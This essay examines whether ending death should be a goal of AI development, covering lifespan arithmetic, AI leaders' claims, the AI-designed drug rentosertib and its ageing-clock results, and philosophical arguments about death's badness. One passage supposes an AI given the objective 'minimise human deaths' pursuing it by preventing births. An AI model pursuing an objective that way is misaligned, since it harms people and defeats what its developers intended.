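# Should ending death be a goal of AI development?

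## What would it mean for AI to end death, and who wants that?

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in discussions of death mainly as a tool for medical research. Several heads of AI companies, along with some philosophers and futurists, hope that future systems will find treatments for the diseases of old age and then for ageing itself, so that people could live for centuries. They usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Many of them also think that superintelligence could kill everyone. But if AI could save people now alive from dying of old age, that might be a reason to accept some of the danger, or to build the technology sooner.

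### What "ending death" could mean

"Ending death" can mean several different things. Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life far beyond the present maximum of about 120 years. People could still age, but more slowly. Biological immortality means not ageing, so a person's yearly chance of death stops rising as they get older. The name is misleading because someone who does not age can still drown or die in a war. True immortality would mean being unable to die, and no technology under discussion would achieve it.

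Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. In adults today the yearly chance of dying, which actuaries call the mortality hazard, doubles roughly every eight years, and this doubling is what makes very long lives so rare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that medicine stops the rise and keeps everyone at the hazard of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That hazard lies between about 0.05% and 0.08% a year, and he takes 0.07%. If a hazard *h* never changes, the chance of still being alive after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the average time remaining is 1/*h*. With *h* at 0.0007 the answer is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The result moves a good deal with the hazard:

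| Yearly chance of death | Average years remaining | Years until half have died |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (roughly that of a 60-year-old in a rich country) | 100 | 69 |
| 0.08% | 1,250 | 870 |
| 0.07% | 1,430 | 990 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,390 |

Lifespans would vary widely around the average. At a death rate of 0.07% a year, about 7% of people would die within the first century and half within the first thousand years, while one in four would live past 2,000. In a population of eight billion, about 5.6 million people would still die each year, or 15,000 a day. Bostrom puts current deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. On these assumptions, ending ageing would prevent about nine-tenths of daily deaths.

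Bostrom calls his estimate of 1,400 years conservative because most deaths in the early twenties have external causes, and he expects superintelligence to reduce accidents, infections and suicidal depression as well. But the estimate could also be too high, since it requires treatments to keep working for a millennium, in bodies older than any doctor has seen, and society to stay as safe as today's rich countries for just as long.

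Few people expect a single treatment to halt ageing, so much of the discussion is about longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea in 2004. It appeals because patients would need to survive only until the next improvement, rather than until a finished cure. But reaching escape velocity would achieve less than the name suggests. If doctors could keep a sixty-year-old woman in the bodily condition of sixty, her remaining life expectancy, as given by ordinary life tables, would stop shrinking, which satisfies the definition. She would still face a yearly chance of death of around 1%, so she could expect about another hundred years, and would have to become young again to reach 1,400.

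Another route is mind uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy of the person, runs as software. Bostrom leaves uploading out of his estimate but notes that uploads with periodic backup copies could last vastly longer, presumably because an accident would erase only what happened since the last backup. Something could still destroy every copy, so this is not true immortality either. Philosophers also dispute whether the software would be the original person or somebody new with that person's memories, in which case uploading would not save the original person's life.

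### From the "common task" to the AI laboratories

People have wished not to die since ancient times, but the proposal that humanity should organise its science around ending death is much more recent. One of its first full statements came from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian. He taught that humanity had a "common task" to master nature, overcome death and bring back to life everyone who had ever died. He thought the living owed this to their ancestors, and he looked to other planets for room to house them all. After his death his pupils published his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Today's AI developers do not promise to raise the dead, which makes delay a more serious ethical problem. If a cure for ageing helps only those who live to see it, each year of delay means more people die permanently. Fedorov's plan gave far less reason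 to hurry, because anyone who died before it succeeded would be brought back.

In the United States, the aim became secular. The extropians, a Californian circle around the philosopher Max More and *Extropy*, the magazine he co-founded in 1988, wanted to use technology to achieve an indefinite lifespan, among other things. Many of them signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In 1998 Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and the association's declaration listed the inevitability of ageing among the limits that technology might remove.

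AI was part of this from early on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been a regular on the extropians' mailing list as a teenager, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and later became the best-known person warning against it. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first investors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized many of these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), joined Google in 2012. He now expects longevity escape velocity in 2032.

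Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not welcome the association with the extropians, though his hopes for the human lifespan are close to theirs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complains that the small community that discusses radical AI futures does so in too science-fictional a tone, and he gives uploaded minds as an example. He also thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms.

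### Four meanings of "a goal of AI development"

Someone who calls ending death a goal of AI development may mean that it is a benefit to hope for, a target for AI in medicine, a reason to build superintelligence sooner, or an objective to give to an AI system. A person can accept one of these without the others, but people often shift between them. Most of what AI leaders have said in public commits them only to hoping for it.

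Amodei's 2024 essay is the most detailed version of that hope from anyone running an AI company. He imagines AI systems that do everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. He guesses that such systems, once they exist, could make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he thinks another century of progress, compressed this way, could double it again, to 150. After that, medicine might reach escape velocity, and most people now alive could live as long as they want, "although there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

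He repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025), he said a doubling could come in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists a greatly longer lifespan among the rapid changes that might follow from AI. He still hopes these changes will be positive, but warns that they could "go very wrong". In 2024 he had called uploading almost certainly possible in principle, though probably out of reach within his five to ten years. In 2026 he added that its risks were "disquieting".

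Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, used bolder words at the *Wall Street Journal*'s WSJ Tech event in November 2026. The fullest English version comes from a post on X dated 5 November, which the Portuguese technology site Pplware reprinted in *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha* (2026). In it Brockman speaks of "the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice" and adds, "All of this is possible." He expects significant strides in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months, with the full effects taking longer, but he did not specify how or when death might become optional, as the Colombian magazine Semana noted in *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026). Some coverage was less cautious. The Turkish headline of Sözcü's *OpenAI Başkanı'ndan iddia* had him claiming that death *will* become a choice.

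Making death a choice would take more than ending ageing. If people no longer aged but still had a 0.07% chance of dying each year, half of them would die within a thousand years, most without having chosen to.

Others in the industry make similar claims. Sözcü reports that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, called longer life or even semi-immortality a solvable problem. He reasoned that since nobody has one old arm and one young one, some common mechanism must time the ageing of the whole body, and people could change it. The futurist Peter Diamandis advises people to focus on not dying of anything avoidable before 2030, when he expects AI-led technologies to make escape velocity achievable. But Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said in October 2026 that some AI researchers had taken up smoking because they trusted AI to cure cancer, and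 he called this a mass delusion.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has shown a more personal interest in uploading. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as saying "I'd love that" in a 2016 interview about people uploading their brains into the cloud. It adds that two years later he signed up with Nectome, a start-up, to have his brain digitised when he dies. The writer's conclusion that Altman wants all of humanity to become digital goes further than the quotations do. Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of a merger between people and machines, and in a 2017 blog post he counted close friendship with a chatbot as another form of the merger.

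A target for biomedical AI is a firmer commitment than talk, because an organisation has to put staff and money behind it and can fail to reach it. The published targets are also narrower. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, states its mission as solving all disease with the help of AI. In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, named curing diseases as one of the first two purposes of a $25 billion commitment. Retro Biosciences, a company that Altman has funded, works on ageing directly, but it aims to add ten years to healthy life, which would leave most people well short of the present maximum lifespan. The general missions of the big laboratories are broader and vaguer, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's mentions ageing or death. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to help the world pass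 safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

Governments can also adopt such a target. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that AI's biggest humanitarian benefits will probably come from biomedicine, and he asks drug regulators to prepare. One of his requests concerns surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about. He considers them particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells. A trial that waited to find out whether its participants lived longer could run for decades.

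Bostrom makes a further claim about how fast superintelligence should be built. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, but who would also die without it. He considers only the person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here those who already exist. He concludes that their life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even at a considerable risk of catastrophe. The idea predates his 2026 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes the argument that the person-affecting view favours speed, because people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them.

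Someone can hope that AI will prevent many deaths and still oppose rushing its development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease only a few years before others found the cure. The essay also calls on developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled that he had joined the field in 2014 to speed up biomedical research. He rejected the idea that AI is like a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the people who build and govern it can change the odds. Bostrom would not deny this. In his fuller model, safety work lowers the risk over time, so the question is how many deaths from ordinary causes a given delay is worth.

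The last and most literal meaning is that developers could make preventing death an objective of an AI system itself, which it would pursue in all its decisions. Neither Amodei nor Brockman describes this. A system told to find a drug for one disease has a bounded task, and people can check the result. The goal "minimise the number of human deaths" has no such bounds, and a system could meet it in ways that nobody wants, such as preventing births so that fewer people exist to die. The line between a medical target and a system's own objective may become less clear, however. The AI in Amodei's 2024 essay works on its own for days or weeks, choosing and directing experiments. The more of the research such a system runs, the more it matters how its developers word the goal.

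## Could AI end ageing, and would that take superintelligence?

Most people in rich countries die of heart disease, cancer, dementia or another disease of old age. Curing these diseases with AI would not come close to ending death. It would add far fewer years than people expect, because the risk of death rises so steeply with age.

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates grow by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. This is now called Gompertz's law, and today the rates double about every eight years. A 60-year-old woman with a 1% chance of dying within the year will face about 2% at 68, 4% at 76 and 32% at 100. Suppose a cure removes the cause of a quarter of all deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in many rich countries. Her risk at 60 drops to 0.75%, but it keeps doubling every eight years. The cure has in effect made her 3.3 years younger,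 because other diseases bring her risk back to 1% after 8 × log₂(1/0.75) = 3.3 years.

The same arithmetic gives the average time remaining to a 60-year-old under different kinds of progress:

| What medicine achieves | Average years remaining at 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 22 |
| Removes a quarter of deaths at every age | 25 |
| Removes half of deaths at every age | 29 |
| Slows ageing, so that risk doubles every 16 years | 32 |
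| Removes nine-tenths of deaths at every age | 45 |
| Stops ageing at 60 and cures nothing | 100 |

Someone who stopped ageing at 60, with no new protection against any disease, could expect more than twice as many further years as someone protected by medicine from nine-tenths of all causes of death. Curing single diseases may also leave people sick for more of their lives. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that such treatment prolongs illness by keeping patients alive without restoring their general health.

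Doubling life expectancy to 150, as Amodei hopes, would be harder than his comparison with the twentieth century suggests. Much of that century's gain came from preventing the deaths of children, and a child who survives an infection gains a whole lifetime. Adding another 75 years by lowering adult death rates would mean halving them more than nine times, to less than a six-hundredth of today's level. Amodei acknowledges that the next doubling would need different treatments, ones that slow ageing itself.

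### Have lifespans already stopped rising?

The best-known demographic argument against radical life extension comes from *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024). S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined countries where people live unusually long and found that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990. They estimate that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, in a passage reproduced in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024). Olshansky's team calls radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

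Gompertz's law would lead one to expect a slowdown. Each further eight years of life requires another halving of death rates, and the easiest deaths to prevent have already been eliminated. The ages at which people die have also drawn closer together. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair notes that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while the maximum lifespan did not. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD takes this as evidence that people are approaching an upper limit set by the biology of ageing.

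Critics answer that the trend comes from medicine that never tried to treat ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues this and predicts that an industry targeting the causes of ageing will do much better over several decades, but concedes that few such treatments have reached patients. Blagosklonny adds that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin have all lengthened it.

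The two sides disagree less than the title of Olshansky's paper suggests, since his conclusion holds only if ageing continues at its present pace. His data are good evidence that better cancer drugs and heart surgery won't get people to 150, but they can't show whether a future treatment will slow ageing, because nobody in the data received one.

De Grey's argument for optimism also depends on such a treatment. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair played down fears of extreme longevity by saying that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes life extension, replied that modest success often leads to advances far greater than anyone expected. De Grey, who favours life extension, agreed with Kass on this point. Twenty-two years later, no trial has shown that slowing ageing makes people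 live longer, so the modest success that is supposed to start the process has not yet happened.

### Ways to treat ageing itself

One approach is to remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Clearing them has lengthened the lives of mice. Results in people have been mixed. In a 2019 pilot study, 14 patients with a scarring disease of the lungs could walk further after taking two drugs intended to kill such cells. But there was no placebo group, and patients often do better on a second walking test because they have practised. In 2020, Unity Biotechnology injected a similar kind of drug into arthritic knees in a larger, placebo-controlled trial and found no benefit.

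Partial cellular reprogramming would go further. Biologists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one by switching on a few genes. They hope that switching them on only briefly will make the cell younger while leaving it, say, a skin or liver cell. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of extending life, counts this among the methods that have lengthened animals' lives. Human testing has barely begun. In early 2026 Life Biosciences obtained US permission for a first safety trial, in people with damaged optic nerves. Even a good result would apply only to one small tissue that doctors can reach with a needle. Cells that go too far back can form tumours, and the cancer-cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors, in *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, doubt that anyone could treat the whole body without serious side effects.

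The strongest human evidence is for replacing tissues. Surgeons have transplanted organs for decades, and laboratories can now grow some replacements. In a trial reported in 2025, 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. Replacement also has the advantage that doctors don't need to understand why a tissue aged. But it cannot work for the whole brain, because a patient with a new brain would not be the same person. And a patient with a new heart and liver still has ageing blood vessels and an ageing immune system.

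Uploading would avoid the body's ageing, but nobody has evidence from humans that it would work. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone does not include everything a computer would need to run a brain.

AI could help with all of these. So far, though, its most advanced contribution to the treatment of ageing is an ordinary pill.

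### The case of rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason and mostly affects older people. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but cannot reverse it.

Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI at two stages in developing rentosertib. One system searched data from scarred tissue, along with research papers and patents, for proteins that might drive the disease, and gave extra weight to those connected with ageing. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK first in its class. Another system proposed molecules that would block the enzyme. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development.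 The paper also reports a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

The next trial, a phase 2a study, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. However, seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, stopped treatment because of liver damage, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

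The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. These averages come from fewer than 20 people per group. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the treated group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo, so the ranges overlap considerably. Patients on that dose reported less trouble with coughing, but most other quality-of-life measures were inconclusive.

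In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase 3 trial of rentosertib with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. It will run at 47 centres in China and measure how fast lung capacity declines over the year, Respiratory Therapy reports. The trial should settle whether the drug helps the lungs, but not the question about ageing that made the drug famous two months later.

### Six clocks and 42 patients

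In September 2026 Insilico and academic collaborators published an analysis of blood samples from the phase 2a trial, using six ageing clocks. An ageing clock is a statistical model, trained on data from thousands of people, that estimates a person's age or risk of death from biological measurements. If a 60-year-old's blood proteins resemble those of a typical 65-year-old, the clock gives an age of 65.

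The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026) reports 43 patients, but the company and the journal's published reviews both give 42. The patients gave samples before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks, and the laboratory measured 2,841 proteins in each sample. All six clocks estimated lower ages for treated patients. The largest change came at week four in the group taking 30 mg twice a day. The clocks trained on calendar age estimated that this group was 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard professor who helped build one of the clocks, told The Star that this was the first study to show clearly that treatment could reduce predicted biological age.

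The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers made 54 comparisons across six clocks, three doses and three time points, and 21 were statistically significant. When they shuffled the patients' labels at random, an average of only 0.15 were significant. So the drug probably changed the blood proteins that the clocks use.

Whether it changed ageing is much less certain, as Nature Biotechnology's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows. Severe lung disease alters many of the same proteins as old age, so a drug that calmed the disease would lower the clock readings even if it did nothing to ageing. One referee judged the results "entirely consistent with pure disease modification without any aging-specific effect". Agreement among the six clocks doesn't rule this out, because they share many proteins and the disease could skew them all in the same direction.

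Two other details count against a strong interpretation. The group whose lungs improved most, on 60 mg once a day, did not have the most consistent fall in clock age. Many clock readings also moved back towards their starting point between weeks four and twelve, while patients were still taking the drug. The researchers replied that only 5% to 9% of the changes in individual proteins were temporary, and suggested that the fading might come from the way the clocks work. That may be right, but it would also be a reason to be cautious about the clock readings at week four.

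In their replies to the referees, the researchers said they had removed or toned down their claims about rejuvenation, but the company's publicity was less cautious. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) says the six models "unanimously indicated that rentosertib reversed predicted biological age". Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, went on to discuss what adding three years to everyone's life would be worth.

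A clock reading that is three years lower does not necessarily mean three more years of life. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* found that faster ageing of particular organs predicted illness and death among 43,616 people in the UK Biobank. But a measurement can predict death without causing it. Grey hair, for example, is more common among people who will die soon, but dyeing it does not make them live longer. To show that clock readings can be used in place of survival data, researchers would need trials in which treatments that lowered the readings also made people live longer. Nobody has run such a trial. A more modest next step, which the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt asks for in Mondaq's *Can Generative AI Help Us Live Longer?*, would be to test rentosertib in healthy volunteers, who have no lung disease to confuse the result.

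### What more intelligence might not speed up

Proving that a drug lengthens life requires a very large trial. Suppose a treatment gave 60-year-olds the death risk of 57-year-olds. By Gompertz's law, it would cut their death rate by about 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 460 deaths across two equal groups, which means following some 8,500 people for five years. Trials of possible ageing drugs are far smaller. Insilico's researchers cite, in their own defence, a review of 22 rapamycin trials in which the median trial had 38 participants and lasted 82 days.

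Greater intelligence could help by finding more effective drugs, which can be tested in smaller trials because large effects are easier to detect. A trial of a treatment that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths, or some 1,400 participants followed for five years. But however intelligent its designer, the trial would still have to run until enough participants had died. A five-year trial also couldn't show whether a treatment remains safe for fifty years, which matters a great deal if people are to take it for centuries.

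Missing data are another obstacle. The referees asked Insilico's researchers for lung biopsies, samples from week eight and comparisons with healthy people. Nobody had taken the biopsies or samples, the trial's rules did not allow further tests on the patients' material, and the researchers said collecting data from healthy people could take years. Reasoning, however advanced, cannot replace these missing measurements. An AI system could have planned a better trial from the start, but somebody would still have had to recruit the patients and draw their blood.

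Most of rentosertib's development time has come after the molecule was designed. Insilico says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, a saving of one to three years. The company chose rentosertib as a candidate in early 2021, but the drug was only starting phase 3 more than five years later. Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it at most 18 months sooner.

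Some of this delay comes from rules and habits that people could change. Regulators do not license drugs based on readings from ageing clocks, and they do not treat ageing as a disease, which makes it hard to run a trial for ageing alone. They could accept early measurements once researchers had shown that these predict survival, and governments could pay for larger trials run in parallel. A person with two years to live might reasonably take a treatment that nobody has tested for long. Trials therefore set no fixed minimum on how long progress must take, but they make it doubtful that a cure for ageing would follow within a few years of superintelligence.

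### Specialised AI or superintelligence?

Rentosertib suggests that specialised AI can contribute a lot to drug development. The systems behind it find targets and design molecules but have no general ability to plan or act in the world. The drug's developer says they have helped produce 31 drug candidates. If trials and data collection are the slowest steps, replacing these tools with a superintelligence would save little time on each drug. Researchers could make much progress by using existing tools and spending more on experiments.

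Ageing, however, may suit specialised tools much less well than a single disease does. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because it could learn from known shapes that biologists had collected over decades. There is no comparable data on people whose ageing has slowed. Ageing also involves many processes, and treating one can make another worse. For example, helping cells divide more readily can make them more likely to turn cancerous. Someone has to decide which questions to ask, notice misleading measurements and work out how to combine treatments. Human scientists do this now, and it may be the slowest part of their work. The AI biologists Amodei imagines would take it over, but a system could match good human scientists at it without being superintelligent.

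A superintelligence might also find something people would never have thought of, such as a way to repair every tissue at once or to simulate a body well enough to replace many trials. But a simulation is only as trustworthy as the experiments it has been checked against, and there are none on bodies aged 150. The argument for superintelligence is therefore strongest for discoveries that depend mainly on thought, and weaker for treatments that people can trust only after long experience.

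There is little reason to think that adding another ten or twenty years of healthy life would take superintelligence rather than specialised AI. Drugs that slow ageing somewhat would be enough, and existing institutions know how to find and test them. But no one has stopped ageing altogether in any mammal, so it is hard to say what kind of intelligence that would take, or whether a long series of partial treatments would ever achieve it. Superintelligence might get there decades sooner, which would matter enormously to people who are already old. Still, the more progress specialised AI can make in the meantime, the fewer people will die while others take the time to make superintelligence safe.

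## Is death bad for the person who dies?

The case for curing ageing rests partly on the belief that death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who taught in Athens around 300 BC, denied this. If he was right, someone who dies a year before a cure arrives suffers no misfortune by missing it.

### Epicurus and Lucretius

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, gives the argument in a few lines. Good and bad require awareness, and death is the end of awareness. While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. So death harms neither the living nor the dead. The argument needs some premises that he left unstated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) supplies them. In outline:

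1. Only experiences are good or bad in themselves.
2. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
3. Anything else can be bad for a person only by causing her to have bad experiences.
4. Being dead causes her no experiences at all.
5. So being dead is not bad for her.

The conclusion applies only to being dead, and dying can hurt a great deal. An Epicurean could welcome much of the medicine that AI companies promise, because ageing makes people ill for years before it kills them, but he would not want treatment simply to live longer. Epicurus said that a sensible person prefers the most pleasant life to the longest, just as he prefers the most pleasant meal to the largest. Epicurus also thought that anyone who accepted his argument would stop longing for immortality, which would make ending death unnecessary.

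His Roman follower Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura*, added a comparison with the time before birth. He and his readers felt no distress when Carthage threatened Rome, more than a century before he wrote, because they did not exist yet. They will not exist after their deaths either, so nothing that happens then can trouble them. Nobody grieves over the time before they were born, and Lucretius concludes that it makes no sense to dread the time after they die.

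### What death takes away

Most philosophers who reject the argument reject its third premise. Suppose a doctor mistakenly gives a woman a drug that leaves her unconscious through her daughter's wedding. The drug causes her no pain, but it is bad for her because of what she misses. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that death is likewise bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. This view, now known as the deprivation account, doesn't require being dead to be unpleasant.

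Nagel also doubts that a misfortune has to be felt. A man whose friends despise him behind his back is unlucky even if he never finds out. Nagel's strongest example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. He is well looked after and doesn't mind his condition, yet almost everyone would say the injury was terrible for him. To see why, we have to compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had.

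An Epicurean can reply that the injured man still exists, and ask when a dead woman, who does not, is worse off. Some philosophers answer that she is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. But this treats her as having a level of well-being after death, and a corpse has no such level, not even zero. Comparing whole lives is simpler. If Hilda dies at 25 and would otherwise have had thirty more years, most of them happy, her actual life contains less good than the longer one would have. This need not be true at any particular moment. Nagel points out that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though it would be odd to ask when. This seems to answer the question of timing well enough, provided that a person's life as a whole can go better or worse for her.

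Lucretius's argument is harder to answer. Nagel replies that a person could have died later than she did but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. So her death, unlike her late birth, takes time from her. Nagel was not satisfied with this reply. In a footnote he describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of people who grow from spores that have existed for thousands of years and could have hatched at any time. These people could have been born far earlier, yet they would probably still mind their deaths more than their late births. Frozen embryos are a real case that raises the same doubt, since a clinic could have thawed one years earlier.

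A better reply is that people care about the future in a way they do not care about the past. Most of us would much rather have a painful operation behind us than ahead of us, and we prefer our pleasures to be still to come. John Martin Fischer and Anthony Brueckner used this preference to defend the deprivation account, and Cyr defends their view that it is rational to feel differently about the two periods in *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*. Derek Parfit agreed that the preference explains why we mind death more than not having been born earlier, but thought we would be better off without it. We also have a practical reason to care more about the future. A woman raising a child or writing a book needs more time ahead of her to finish, and an earlier birth would not help.

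### The same death at 30 and at 90

If death is bad because of what it takes away, some deaths are much worse than others. Nagel compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. He adds that if people normally lived for a thousand years, dying at 80 would be a tragedy.

Suppose two women, aged 30 and 90, die in the same road accident. By Gompertz's law, with the same death rates as before, the younger woman would otherwise have lived another 49 years on average and the older woman another five. If all those years would have been equally good, the accident was about ten times as bad for the younger woman.

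Now suppose the accident happens after medicine can restore people to the health of their early twenties and keep them there. At Bostrom's yearly death rate of 0.07%, each woman loses an average of 1,430 years of life.

| What medicine can do | Average years lost by dying at 30 | Average years lost by dying at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does today | 49 | 5 |
| Stop ageing but not reverse it | 1,350 | 7 |
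| Restore and maintain the health of the early twenties | 1,430 | 1,430 |

The accident is the same in every row, but rejuvenation makes it nearly 300 times as bad for the older woman, so that the two deaths are equally bad. A treatment that only stopped ageing would make the difference between them much larger, because a 90-year-old would still have a 90-year-old's risk of dying.

Murdering a 40-year-old is as wrong as murdering a 30-year-old, even though the older victim loses less. In *Death, Killing, and War*, McMahan argues that killing is wrong mainly because it fails to respect the person killed, whose worth does not depend on how many good years she has left.

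A person who dies before a cure exists loses more if she was likely to live until it arrived. If the cure is thirty years away, a 30-year-old has about a 90% chance of reaching it, so by dying today she loses about 1,300 years. A 90-year-old has almost no chance, so she loses the same five years she would lose if no cure were coming. If the cure is only five years away, the 90-year-old has a 43% chance of reaching it and loses about 620 years.

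These figures count a small chance of a very long life as something a person can lose, which not everyone accepts. Suppose you have a winning lottery ticket and decide to give it to me, but die before you can hand it over. I would have been much richer if you had lived, but it seems strange to say that your death harmed me. Nagel suggests that missing a possibility may be a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic enough, and the philosopher Kai Draper argues that very improbable goods do not count. A 1% chance of receiving the cure would add 14 years to the older woman's loss, nearly three times everything else she stood to lose. Someone who agrees with Draper would leave those 14 years out, at least until the cure became more likely.

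Nagel also considers the objection that a limit shared by the whole species is no misfortune, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. He replies that people know from experience what they will lose when they die, whereas a mole has never known sight. Six months of agony before death would be no less bad if everyone were bound to suffer it. In any case, once a cure for aging existed, dying of old age would no longer be a limit everyone shared.

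On the deprivation account, curing ageing would more than double the total years of life lost to death annually. The 5.6 million people who would still die each year after a cure would lose 1,430 years each, or eight billion years in total. Today about 62 million people die each year, and even if each of them lost 50 years, which is far too many, the total would be 3.1 billion. This is no reason to reject the cure, since people would be losing years they could never have hoped for without it. But it does show that minimising the harm done by death is a poor goal. A government could reduce that harm by making everyone's future not worth living, because then nobody would lose anything good by dying.

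### How much does year 900 matter now?

Measuring the badness of death by the years lost gives implausible results for deaths at the start of life. *When is death worst for you?* (2009) points out that on the simplest deprivation account, the worst time to die is the moment you come into existence, because you lose everything. The death of an embryo would then be worse for it than a 20-year-old's death is for her, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan notes that about two-thirds of human embryos die naturally before birth, yet no scientifically advanced country spends more than a tiny part of its medical research budget on preventing these deaths.

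In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan proposes that the badness of a death depends on how much good life the person loses and how strongly she is connected, when she dies, to the self who would have lived it. Memories, beliefs, intentions and character that carry over from one time to another strengthen the connection. An embryo has none of these, so it has little or no interest in the adult life it might have had.

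The idea comes from one of Parfit's thought experiments. A surgeon divides a dying man's brain and transplants one half into each of his two identical triplet brothers. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two different people, so Parfit concludes that he no longer exists. But the man has not lost what he would lose in an ordinary death. His psychological connection to the people who wake up must therefore be what gave him reason to care about his future, and such connections can be stronger or weaker.

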